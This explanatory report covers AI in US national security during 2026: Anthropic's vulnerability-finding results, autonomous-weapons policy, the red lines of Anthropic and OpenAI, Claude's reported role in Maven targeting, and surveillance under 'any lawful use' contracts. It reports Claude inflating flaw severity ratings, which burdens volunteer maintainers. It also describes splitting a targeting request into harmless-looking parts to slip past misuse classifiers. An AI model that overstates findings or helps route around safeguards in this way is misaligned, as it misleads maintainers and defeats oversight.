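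Later totals are much larger. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that 33 partners did so, and that there have been more than 9,300 patches (software repairs) so far. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, although a single patch can fix several.

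The open-source work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The high 94% confirmation rate may not apply to the other 31,000 or so possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) relays a warning, made about an earlier version of these figures, that reviewers probably received the best candidates. More than half of the reports also went to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

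Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software vulnerabilities, is the project's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's higher figure of 629 comes from a separate summary of the same program, and the company should explain the difference. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported. They have patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic did report, which is still low.

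Garrity also notes that attackers have used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are as dangerous as the company implied. The low number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders repaired them in time, as Anthropic would hope.

Severity ratings are better evidence for the criticism. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Mythos Preview gave the highest rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates tasks across computers. Its maintainers rated the flaw 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. The model had read the code but lacked enough information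 about how people run it. Epoch AI believes Mythos Preview judges severity better than older models, which may well be true even if it still exaggerates.

Bad ratings and false alarms waste the time of the maintainers who fix the flaws, many of them volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. According to VulnCheck, the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. Anthropic said in May that the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them.

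### How much a head start is worth

A hypothetical example shows why repair matters so much. Suppose defenders know about 1,000 flaws, fix 5% of the remaining ones each week, and have 30 weeks before attackers get a model that can find those still unfixed. After *t* weeks, 1,000 × (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup> flaws remain, where *p* is the share fixed each week. After 30 weeks, that leaves 1,000 × 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 215.

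| Share fixed each week | Open after 10 weeks | Open after 30 weeks | Open after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 904 | 740 | 593 |
| 5% | 599 | 215 | 69 |
| 10% | 349 | 42 | 4 |

Doubling the repair rate does about as much good as doubling the lead. At 10% a week, defenders would have 206 open flaws left after 15 weeks. At 1% a week, more than half the flaws would still be open after a year.

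Thirty weeks is close to the seven months by which Mythos Preview beat Epoch AI's trend, but its lead over the nearest rival was shorter. A company that stayed three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would catch up in about four months, or 17 weeks. At a rate of 5% a week, about 418 flaws would still remain by then. Theft of the model would shorten the lead further.

The weekly repair rate for Anthropic's open-source reports seems to be much lower than 5%. Between May 22 and November 2, the company reported about 3,500 additional flaws and maintainers patched an additional 532, or roughly 150 reports and 23 patches a week. If the reports arrived steadily, maintainers fixed about 0.8% of the open ones each week. The true rate for genuine flaws is probably higher, because some reports were false alarms, some were very recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches,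 but it would have to be several times higher to reach 5%.

The formula is also optimistic in assuming that defenders fix a constant share of the flaws each week, so that a longer list means more repairs. A small team of volunteers is more likely to fix a constant number, in which case doubling the reports may only double the backlog. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, and in the meantime an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. However, fixing the most serious flaws first helps more than the totals reflect, because 215 minor flaws are far less worrying than ten that let anyone forge a bank's certificate.

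Companies that own their code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that also proposes repairs, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using an older, publicly available Claude model. Offering a repair along with the report may help volunteers too. Trail of Bits, a security firm that does this for open-source projects, lists 2,036 reported bugs, and maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them (about 23%). That is nearly twice the share for Anthropic's reports, although the projects and bugs differ. Anthropic has begun to support maintainers through the Open Source Security Foundation. A funder who wanted to make good use of the next head start would probably do more good by paying people to write and check repairs than by paying for another scan.

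## Autonomous weapons and human judgment over force

In a February 2026 statement, Amodei excluded fully autonomous weapons from his case for arming democracies. OpenAI announced a similar limit two days later. How much either promise rules out depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much a person must decide.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

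A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and steer the missile. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" is too general, so a drone that searches for such tanks and attacks them unprompted is autonomous.

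An autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised autonomous weapons, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

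### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than a person's approval of every strike. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a "flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

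Suppose a commander sends twelve drones over a stretch of desert to destroy rocket launchers. The commander has checked that nobody lives there, tested the drones on pictures of the launchers and set them to return after two hours. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but a person has judged the type of target, the place and the duration. The drones would be autonomous weapons and would need senior review, which they could pass.

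The directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if it can't. This is a real protection, but the commander's judgment can become outdated. If aid trucks drive into the area an hour after launch, only the drones' software, or an operator who happens to be watching, can prevent an attack on them.

US policy therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and leaves them to decide what is acceptable.

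### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable systems that respect the chain of command.

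The deadline was September 3. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week, treated the update as still to come. On September 16, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since. The law requires it to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, but the notice might not become public.

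Some senators worried that a quick revision might remove safeguards. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over force. Small Wars Journal reported that Arizona's other senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. The provision would make the rules harder to relax, but it would keep the flexible word "appropriate" and so would not require a person to approve each strike.

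NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the military approved in April. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the statement does not contradict what the doctrine envisions for the future.

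Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 1, 2027 for its first operations. The command's approved mission focuses on building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Despite the command's name, many of those systems could be semi-autonomous or remotely piloted.

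### Anthropic's argument from readiness

In the February statement, Amodei did not argue that machines should never decide to kill. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His argument was about the present:

1. Today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power such weapons.
2. Without proper oversight, the weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgment that professional troops exercise every day, and the necessary guardrails do not exist yet.
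3. Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that endangers American troops and civilians.
4. So, for now, it will not supply its models for fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, an offer he said it had not accepted.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Models often changed their advice when Jensen and colleagues repeated the same nuclear crisis scenario. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can change its output substantially. But advising a president differs from recognizing a rocket launcher, and there is no public record of how a frontier model performs inside an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes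 that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model that way.

Later evidence for the second premise came from an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the agency's survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Four reported that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but the findings suggest that Amodei had reason to doubt the oversight.

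The Pentagon could reply that its directive already deals with unreliable weapons. Engineers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve it, so a model that is not good enough should fail. Anthropic's blanket exclusion would also block a narrow use that had passed every test. And if safety depends on the whole system and its setting, Anthropic is in a poor position to judge a weapon it has not seen.

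This reply is persuasive about who should test the weapon, but it doesn't oblige a manufacturer to sell a component it considers unfit. It also relies on the Pentagon following its own rules, which the audit gives some reason to doubt. However, Amodei named no test or failure rate that would show a model was ready, which weakens Anthropic's position. Anthropic alone would decide when its objection no longer applied, and the Pentagon could fairly find that unacceptable in a supplier.

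### Objections that better models would not answer

About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of their concerns are about whether the technology is ready, including the risk of accidents and whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. People can also object to these weapons on principle, no matter how well they work.

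One such objection is that killing someone can be justified only if a person has judged that this individual may be killed, and matching sensor data to a pattern is not a judgment. But soldiers have long fired artillery at people they could not see, and nobody judges each person a shell will hit. A defender of the objection can answer that a gunner at least chooses where and when to strike, whereas an autonomous weapon may select the place and time itself, hours after launch. This difference is one of degree, and it supports strict limits on time and area better than it supports a complete ban.

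Another objection is that someone must answer for a wrongful death, but when an autonomous weapon makes a mistake, the commander, the programmers and the testers can each blame the others. A government could partly solve this by making whoever activates the weapon responsible for what it does. That seems fair if the commander was careless, but much less fair if the software failed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

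The US government opposes a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If an autonomous weapon were shown to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, and its oversight were sound, Anthropic's February argument would no longer apply to it. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on principle would still reject it, and would see Anthropic's offer of reliability research as help in building something that should not exist.

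### OpenAI's agreement and its July principles

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language on the same page sets a narrower limit. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and prohibits using them to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

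This clause may exclude very little. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, but a weapon can meet that requirement even if nobody controls each strike. Under a literal reading, the contract would let an OpenAI model direct the desert drones once they had passed senior review.

OpenAI says the contract fixes today's standards, so a later change in law or policy would not loosen them. In the published excerpt, though, the directive's 2023 date appears only in a sentence about testing, and "Department policy" has no date. The full contract may be clearer. Even if the contract did fix the 2023 directive in place, that directive allows autonomous weapons.

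In its July principles, OpenAI says it will not support systems that find and attack targets on their own unless people have given an appropriate level of authorization and set the limits within which the system operates. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and the other constraints, but they don't have to decide on every action the system takes.

| | February agreement | July principles |
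|---|---|---|
| Who sets the required level of human involvement | The law and the Pentagon | OpenAI |
| Approval of each strike | Only where law or policy requires it | Not required if people set the conditions |
| Help with targeting | Allowed if lawful, with human approval where the rules demand it | Allowed, with heightened scrutiny |
| Binding on the Pentagon | Yes | Only if a contract includes them |

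The principles are stricter than the contract in one important way, in that they require more than the Pentagon's formal compliance with its own policy. OpenAI commits itself to asking whether people actually exercise judgment, since reviewers may defer to the machine, lack the time to assess its output or fail to understand it. When it examines a targeting system, it will consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

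The principles are a retreat from the February red line on autonomous weapons, which ruled out directing such weapons at all. The principles would permit it under conditions that people set. OpenAI describes them as an "evolution in our approach". The change may be sensible, because the new test covers what makes a weapon dangerous, but anyone relying on the February announcement should know that the later document omits the flat exclusion.

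### Whether cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons

OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, and the company also argued that fully autonomous weapons would require "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself. It was confident that cloud-only deployment, together with its safeguards, the contract and existing law, made it impossible to use its models in such weapons.

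Suppose forty drones send pictures and their positions to a distant data center. A model there picks out enemy trucks, assigns one to each drone and sends back the coordinates. A small program on each drone then guides it to its truck. Together, the model and the drones select and attack targets without a person's approval, even though no frontier model is on board.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets that "an operator" has selected, and an operator as "a person". A drone that attacks whatever a remote model has selected does not fit that definition, so the drone and the model together should count as an autonomous weapon. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and officials might decide that the software in the data center is not one. To close this gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends updating the definition to include the software that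 combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. It argues that this software is now part of what makes a weapon autonomous.

Running the model in a distant data center does impose limits. If the exchange with the data center takes six seconds, a truck moving at 36 kilometers an hour travels 60 meters before the drone gets its answer. The drone's own program would have to find the truck again, although a parked truck would still be where the model located it. Jamming is a more serious obstacle, because a drone that loses its connection can't receive a new target. One of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons is to fight where communications fail, and they can't rely on a cloud-only model there.

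Running the model in the cloud also lets OpenAI operate and update misuse classifiers, which might catch a request to choose whom to attack. But an engineer could split the work so that one request is to identify vehicles in a picture and another is to match forty vehicles to forty coordinates, much as a delivery company assigns vans to addresses. OpenAI's cleared staff would be more likely to notice this if they could see the whole system. The company has not explained publicly what "in the loop" means for these staff, or whether they can stop a use.

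The June memorandum may weaken this protection further. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. A classifier that blocked target assignments during a battle would seem to do that. OpenAI announced in February that it kept full control over its safeguards, and it is unclear how the Pentagon reconciles this with the memorandum.

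Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical and gives the developer a chance to detect others. It does not make them impossible, so preventing them depends largely on the contract's wording on human control. Maven already connects a remote system to a weapon, with a person's approval still required between them.

### Decision support in Maven, Venezuela and Iran

Decision support is AI that sorts information or proposes options, including targets, while a person formally decides. Neither of Anthropic's red lines excludes it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a program started in 2017 to analyze drone video. Google left the program after employees protested. Maven now combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one map, marks possible targets, and can recommend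 which aircraft and munitions to send. Operators approve or reject the targets and can send their decisions directly to weapons.

The public evidence about Claude's part in operations comes mainly from the press:

- In February 2026 Axios reported that the military had used Claude in its January operation in Venezuela. The model's exact task is not publicly established.
- The Washington Post reported that Claude powered Maven during the Iran war, which began on February 28, and that the system analyzed classified intelligence to suggest, locate and prioritize targets.

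American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, but Claude did not necessarily choose them. Planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, and Maven includes other software, such as programs that recognize objects in images. The reports are good evidence that Claude contributed to targeting, but they don't show how often officers followed its suggestions or how many were wrong.

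Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the company's products, including in Maven.

### The strike on the school in Minab

During the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Amnesty International found that 156 people died, including 120 children, and concluded that the United States had carried out the strike unlawfully. Human Rights Watch called for the strike to be investigated as a war crime. The Pentagon announced its own investigation.

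It is unknown whether Claude had any part in the strike. A model could have proposed the school as a target, summarized old information about the base, or had nothing to do with the decision. Claude's reported use in Maven makes its involvement possible but is not evidence that it contributed to this strike.

In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike, but that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. He was right about the red lines. The strike was outside the United States, so it was not domestic surveillance, and a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon.

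The answer also shows how little those two red lines cover. They would rule out a carefully tested autonomous weapon that attacked only rocket launchers in an empty desert, but allow a hurried target list for a city if an officer approved it. Anthropic can defend the distinction, because an officer can notice that a building is a school and reject it as a target, and can be held accountable for the targets they approve. This defense depends on the officer having enough time and information to judge each target.

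### Whether people check the machine's recommendations

Press reports put Maven's capacity at fewer than 100 targets a day before it used computer vision, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once it also used language models. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If each target needs half an hour of a person's attention, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take about 208 people.

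If a system proposes more targets and no reviewers are added, mistaken approvals can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 2% of the proposed targets are wrong, and unhurried reviewers catch 90% of the errors. Out of 1,000 targets, 20 would be wrong and two of those would be approved. If the same reviewers had to check 5,000 targets and caught only 30% of the errors because they were rushed, they would approve 70 of the 100 wrong targets. That is 35 times as many mistaken approvals from five times as many targets.

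The size of the drop in real reviewers' performance is much less certain. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. Her testimony is informed, but she did not present a measured error rate.

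In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense system classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. British investigators noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. A person made the final decision but had little chance to catch the system's error. One accident with a much older system can't show how often officers using Maven would make a similar mistake, though the time pressure is comparable.

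The share of recommendations that officers reject would not settle the question either, because a low rate could mean that they approve everything or that the recommendations are good. A better test would be to plant known errors, such as a school marked as a barracks, among the targets in an exercise and count how many the officers catch at different speeds. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

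Investigators also need to reconstruct decisions after a real strike. Chapa urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone could audit a targeting system's decisions. Auditing becomes harder as the systems grow more complex. Military Times reports that the Pentagon has lost some of its capacity to investigate civilian harm. In May, the department's inspector general found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

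## "Any lawful use" and the case of domestic surveillance

The Pentagon would rather leave limits on military AI to the law than to its suppliers. A developer that accepts an "any lawful use" term cannot later object that a lawful use of its model violates its usage policy.

Under an "any lawful use" term, an agency still needs legal authority for what it does, and a use that violates a statute falls outside the permission. But in practice the agency's own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and if the program is secret, a court may never review their decision.

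Permission to ask a model for something is also not a promise that the model will do it. A developer could accept the term and still deliver a model trained to refuse some lawful requests, unless another clause forbids that. The permission changes with the law, so if Congress repeals a ban, the developer has already agreed to the uses that become legal.

### The January memorandum and the procurement clause

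Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 made "any lawful use" department policy. It called for models without usage-policy limits on lawful military applications. It also gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put standard language with this term into contracts for AI services. The Pentagon was already pressing Anthropic to accept the term, and the memorandum extended the demand to other suppliers.

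The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, drafted a similar rule in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* described the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic as background to the draft.

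Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies, but vendors did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would apparently have had to switch off a filter that blocked surveillance requests, but could have kept a refusal that the model learned in training. This distinction is strange, since a filter and a trained refusal can serve the same company policy.

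The draft was less absolute in other respects. An agency and a vendor could agree to revise the license for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have changed the "any lawful" default. Vendors also had to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently wanted to keep some protections.

After objections from industry, GSA published a much narrower version on June 17. Its license is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA also removed the ban on policy-based refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

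GSA issued the clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. The government still gets a license to use the model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) lists three changes to the intellectual-property terms since June. None of them restores the wider license, so the June limits presumably still apply. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that, as in the March draft, the clause prevails where it conflicts with a vendor's policies or terms of service.

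Precedence matters less now that the license is narrower. Suppose an agency orders a model to summarize letters about veterans' benefits. That order doesn't conflict with a vendor's ban on surveillance, and the license doesn't entitle the agency to track the people who wrote the letters. If the order instead included analyzing purchased location records, the vendor would have agreed to that work by signing and could hardly cite its usage policy afterward. Vendors therefore need to read the scope of work carefully and raise any objections before they sign.

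Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’* that an official could still try to use the clause's wording on accuracy and objectivity to coerce a vendor. Anex-Ries nevertheless considered the final text a significant improvement.

The clause applies only to purchases through GSA, which adopted it as a deviation from its regulations and still plans a formal rulemaking. The Pentagon has separate agreements with developers, so GSA's retreat did not remove "any lawful use" from those agreements.

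### The government's argument

The government's case starts with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, but nobody elected the head of Anthropic. Congress can cut off money for a military program, and an officer who breaks the law can face a court-martial. A truck manufacturer doesn't approve where an army drives, and it is hard to see why a software company should have that kind of control. Statutes and the Constitution already limit what the armed forces may do, and a second set of limits from each supplier would make operations harder to plan. In the worst case, a supplier could withdraw a system in the middle of a mission while troops were relying on it.

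Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. That doesn't oblige a company to supply the tools for all of them. An elected government can decide to run a surveillance program, but it still needs a company willing to sell it the software.

The Pentagon has a better argument based on the small number of suppliers. One refusal would matter little if dozens of companies sold comparable models, but if the few suppliers all set the same limit, they could keep an elected government from doing something that Congress allows. The government could train its own models, but that would be slow and expensive. A developer's right to refuse is therefore easier to defend when the customer can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon could in 2026.

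The law sets limits, but people often can't enforce them against a secret program. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Secrecy kept them from proving this injury, so the Court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. Even if an official sincerely promises to stay within the law, outsiders may have no way to find out whether the official's reading of the law is right.

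The danger to troops depends on how a supplier enforces its limits. A company that can switch off a model during a battle is a serious risk, but commanders can plan around a restriction that both sides agreed to before delivery. Anthropic has no back door into Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems, so it could not have cut the model off remotely, though Claude's training could still lead it to refuse a request at a bad moment.

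A contract can also guarantee supply without allowing every lawful use. GSA's June license was irrevocable for the duration of the work but limited to the agreed purposes. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic for similar terms, which would have resolved the Pentagon's most practical objection and left only the disagreement about who sets the limits.

### The developers' argument

A developer can answer that sellers are generally free to decline a sale or attach conditions to it. Amodei adds that the Pentagon is equally free to choose contractors who suit it better. If the dispute involved only these two freedoms, each side could have walked away. The harder question is whether the government may also punish a company for refusing, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

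Developers also know the limits of their products better than most customers do. This supports Anthropic's exclusion of fully autonomous weapons, since Amodei's objection there was that the models are unreliable. It does little to support the exclusion of mass surveillance, because Amodei is mainly worried about a model that does the job well. Developers' technical knowledge doesn't make them authorities on how much privacy citizens should have.

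The surveillance red line therefore rests mostly on the claim that the law has fallen behind. Legislators wrote many of the rules when watching everyone would have taken far too many people, and AI may remove that obstacle. If so, there is good reason for some limit now. It is less clear whether a developer should set that limit, or for how long. A company could keep its own limit until Congress acts, but then it should describe the kind of law that would be enough. Amodei's February statement didn't do this, so Anthropic could call any new statute inadequate.

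Congress's silence on these practices is not necessarily a decision to allow them, because legislators can also fail to act when they can't agree. But the government might argue that Congress has known about the practices for years and has chosen not to act. That argument puts the burden on developers to explain, from the details of what the law now permits, why their judgment should prevail over a legislature's inaction.

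### How agencies buy location and browsing records

Many phone apps collect their users' locations and share them with advertising companies. Data brokers gather these records from many apps and sell them, usually labeled with the phone's ID number instead of the owner's name. Brokers get browsing histories in similar ways.

Under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, investigators generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's movements from a phone company. A separate statute restricts phone and internet providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers. Government lawyers have also read *Carpenter* as applying when the government forces a company to hand over records, not when it buys them. Under that reading, an agency can buy much the same location data without a warrant.

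The Pentagon has made such purchases. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, and that its lawyers had approved the practice. Senator Ron Wyden, who investigated it, told The Intercept that the Pentagon has bought and analyzed Americans' location, browsing and other data for years.

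Defenders of these purchases can argue that it would be odd to bar only the American military from looking at records that a hedge fund or a foreign spy agency can buy. But the government, unlike a hedge fund, can detain people, which is part of why the Constitution limits its searches.

### What AI adds

A single location record shows only that a phone was at a certain place at a certain time. Suppose a phone is in a building where 40 adults live every night, and on weekdays it is at a hospital that employs 2,000 of a city's 1,000,000 adults. If people's homes and jobs were unrelated, there would be about a 92% chance (0.998<sup>39</sup>) that none of the other 39 residents worked at the hospital. Someone with lists of the residents and staff could therefore usually identify the phone's owner from these two places. The same records might then show which clinic the owner visits, which church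 they attend and where they spend their weekends.

Ordinary database software has matched records like these for decades. A language model can also read related material that is less structured, such as court filings and posts under a nickname, assess whether it all concerns the same person, and write up what it infers. An official could ask for all this in plain English.

AI would change the cost of domestic surveillance most of all. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to compile a profile of one person. Profiling everyone in a city of one million would take 3 million hours, or 1,500 analysts working for a year. If a model could do it for 20 cents a person, profiling the whole city would cost $200,000. The real figures may be quite different, and many of the profiles would contain mistakes. But a shortage of analysts would no longer protect people whom nobody has a particular reason to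 investigate.

Under a bare "any lawful use" term, the developer could not object to this program if the purchases were legal and the agency had an authorized purpose. Pentagon rules on intelligence work require such a purpose. This is a real limit, but it restricts why an agency can build profiles much more than how many it can build. Amodei's claim that the law lags is therefore persuasive for purchased data, regardless of who should fix the law.

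### OpenAI's original wording and the March amendment

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and then tried to exclude this kind of surveillance. Its original terms required any handling of "private information" in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, an executive order on intelligence and the relevant Pentagon directives. The terms also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, and domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it.

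Most of this language repeated duties the Pentagon already had. The ban on unconstrained monitoring added little, since any program with rules is arguably constrained. An agency could also have argued that information anyone can buy isn't private, so the clause didn't cover purchased records.

After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on March 2. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI describes the sentences as additional language, so the original text presumably still applies.

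The amendment is a substantial improvement. It names purchased data, and it omits the word "mass", so on its face it forbids deliberately tracking even one American. That is broader than Anthropic's red line. In another way it is narrower than a ban on surveillance within the country, because "U.S. persons" means mainly citizens and permanent residents. A few hypothetical cases show the difference:

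| Use of the model | Original wording | With the March amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling every citizen in a city from purchased records | Arguably allowed if lawful | Prohibited, if profiling counts as surveillance or monitoring |
| Tracking one American officer suspected of selling secrets | Allowed if lawful | Prohibited, if read literally |
| Tracking a foreign diplomat and recording the Americans the diplomat meets | Allowed if lawful | Probably allowed, because the Americans are not the target |
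| Profiling foreign students in the United States | Allowed if lawful | Outside the new ban |

### "Consistent with applicable laws" and "intentionally"

The amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it bans only the surveillance that those laws already forbid. The Intercept objects that the government claims to follow the law in all its surveillance programs, so the phrase would not restrain any of them. The Pentagon might favor the narrower reading because a literal ban would stop the counterintelligence investigation of the suspected officer, which few people would oppose.

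But the sentence about purchased data would then have almost no effect, because the government considers its purchases legal. Courts generally try not to read a contract in a way that makes part of it pointless. OpenAI therefore has the stronger argument, although the two sides could have avoided the dispute by leaving out those four words.

The word "intentionally" is a more serious weakness. Intelligence agencies that target foreigners often pick up information about Americans too. They call this incidental collection, meaning that it is secondary to the targeting, but an agency may know that it will happen. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "Not wittingly". Within months, documents that Edward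 Snowden leaked showed that the NSA did so routinely.

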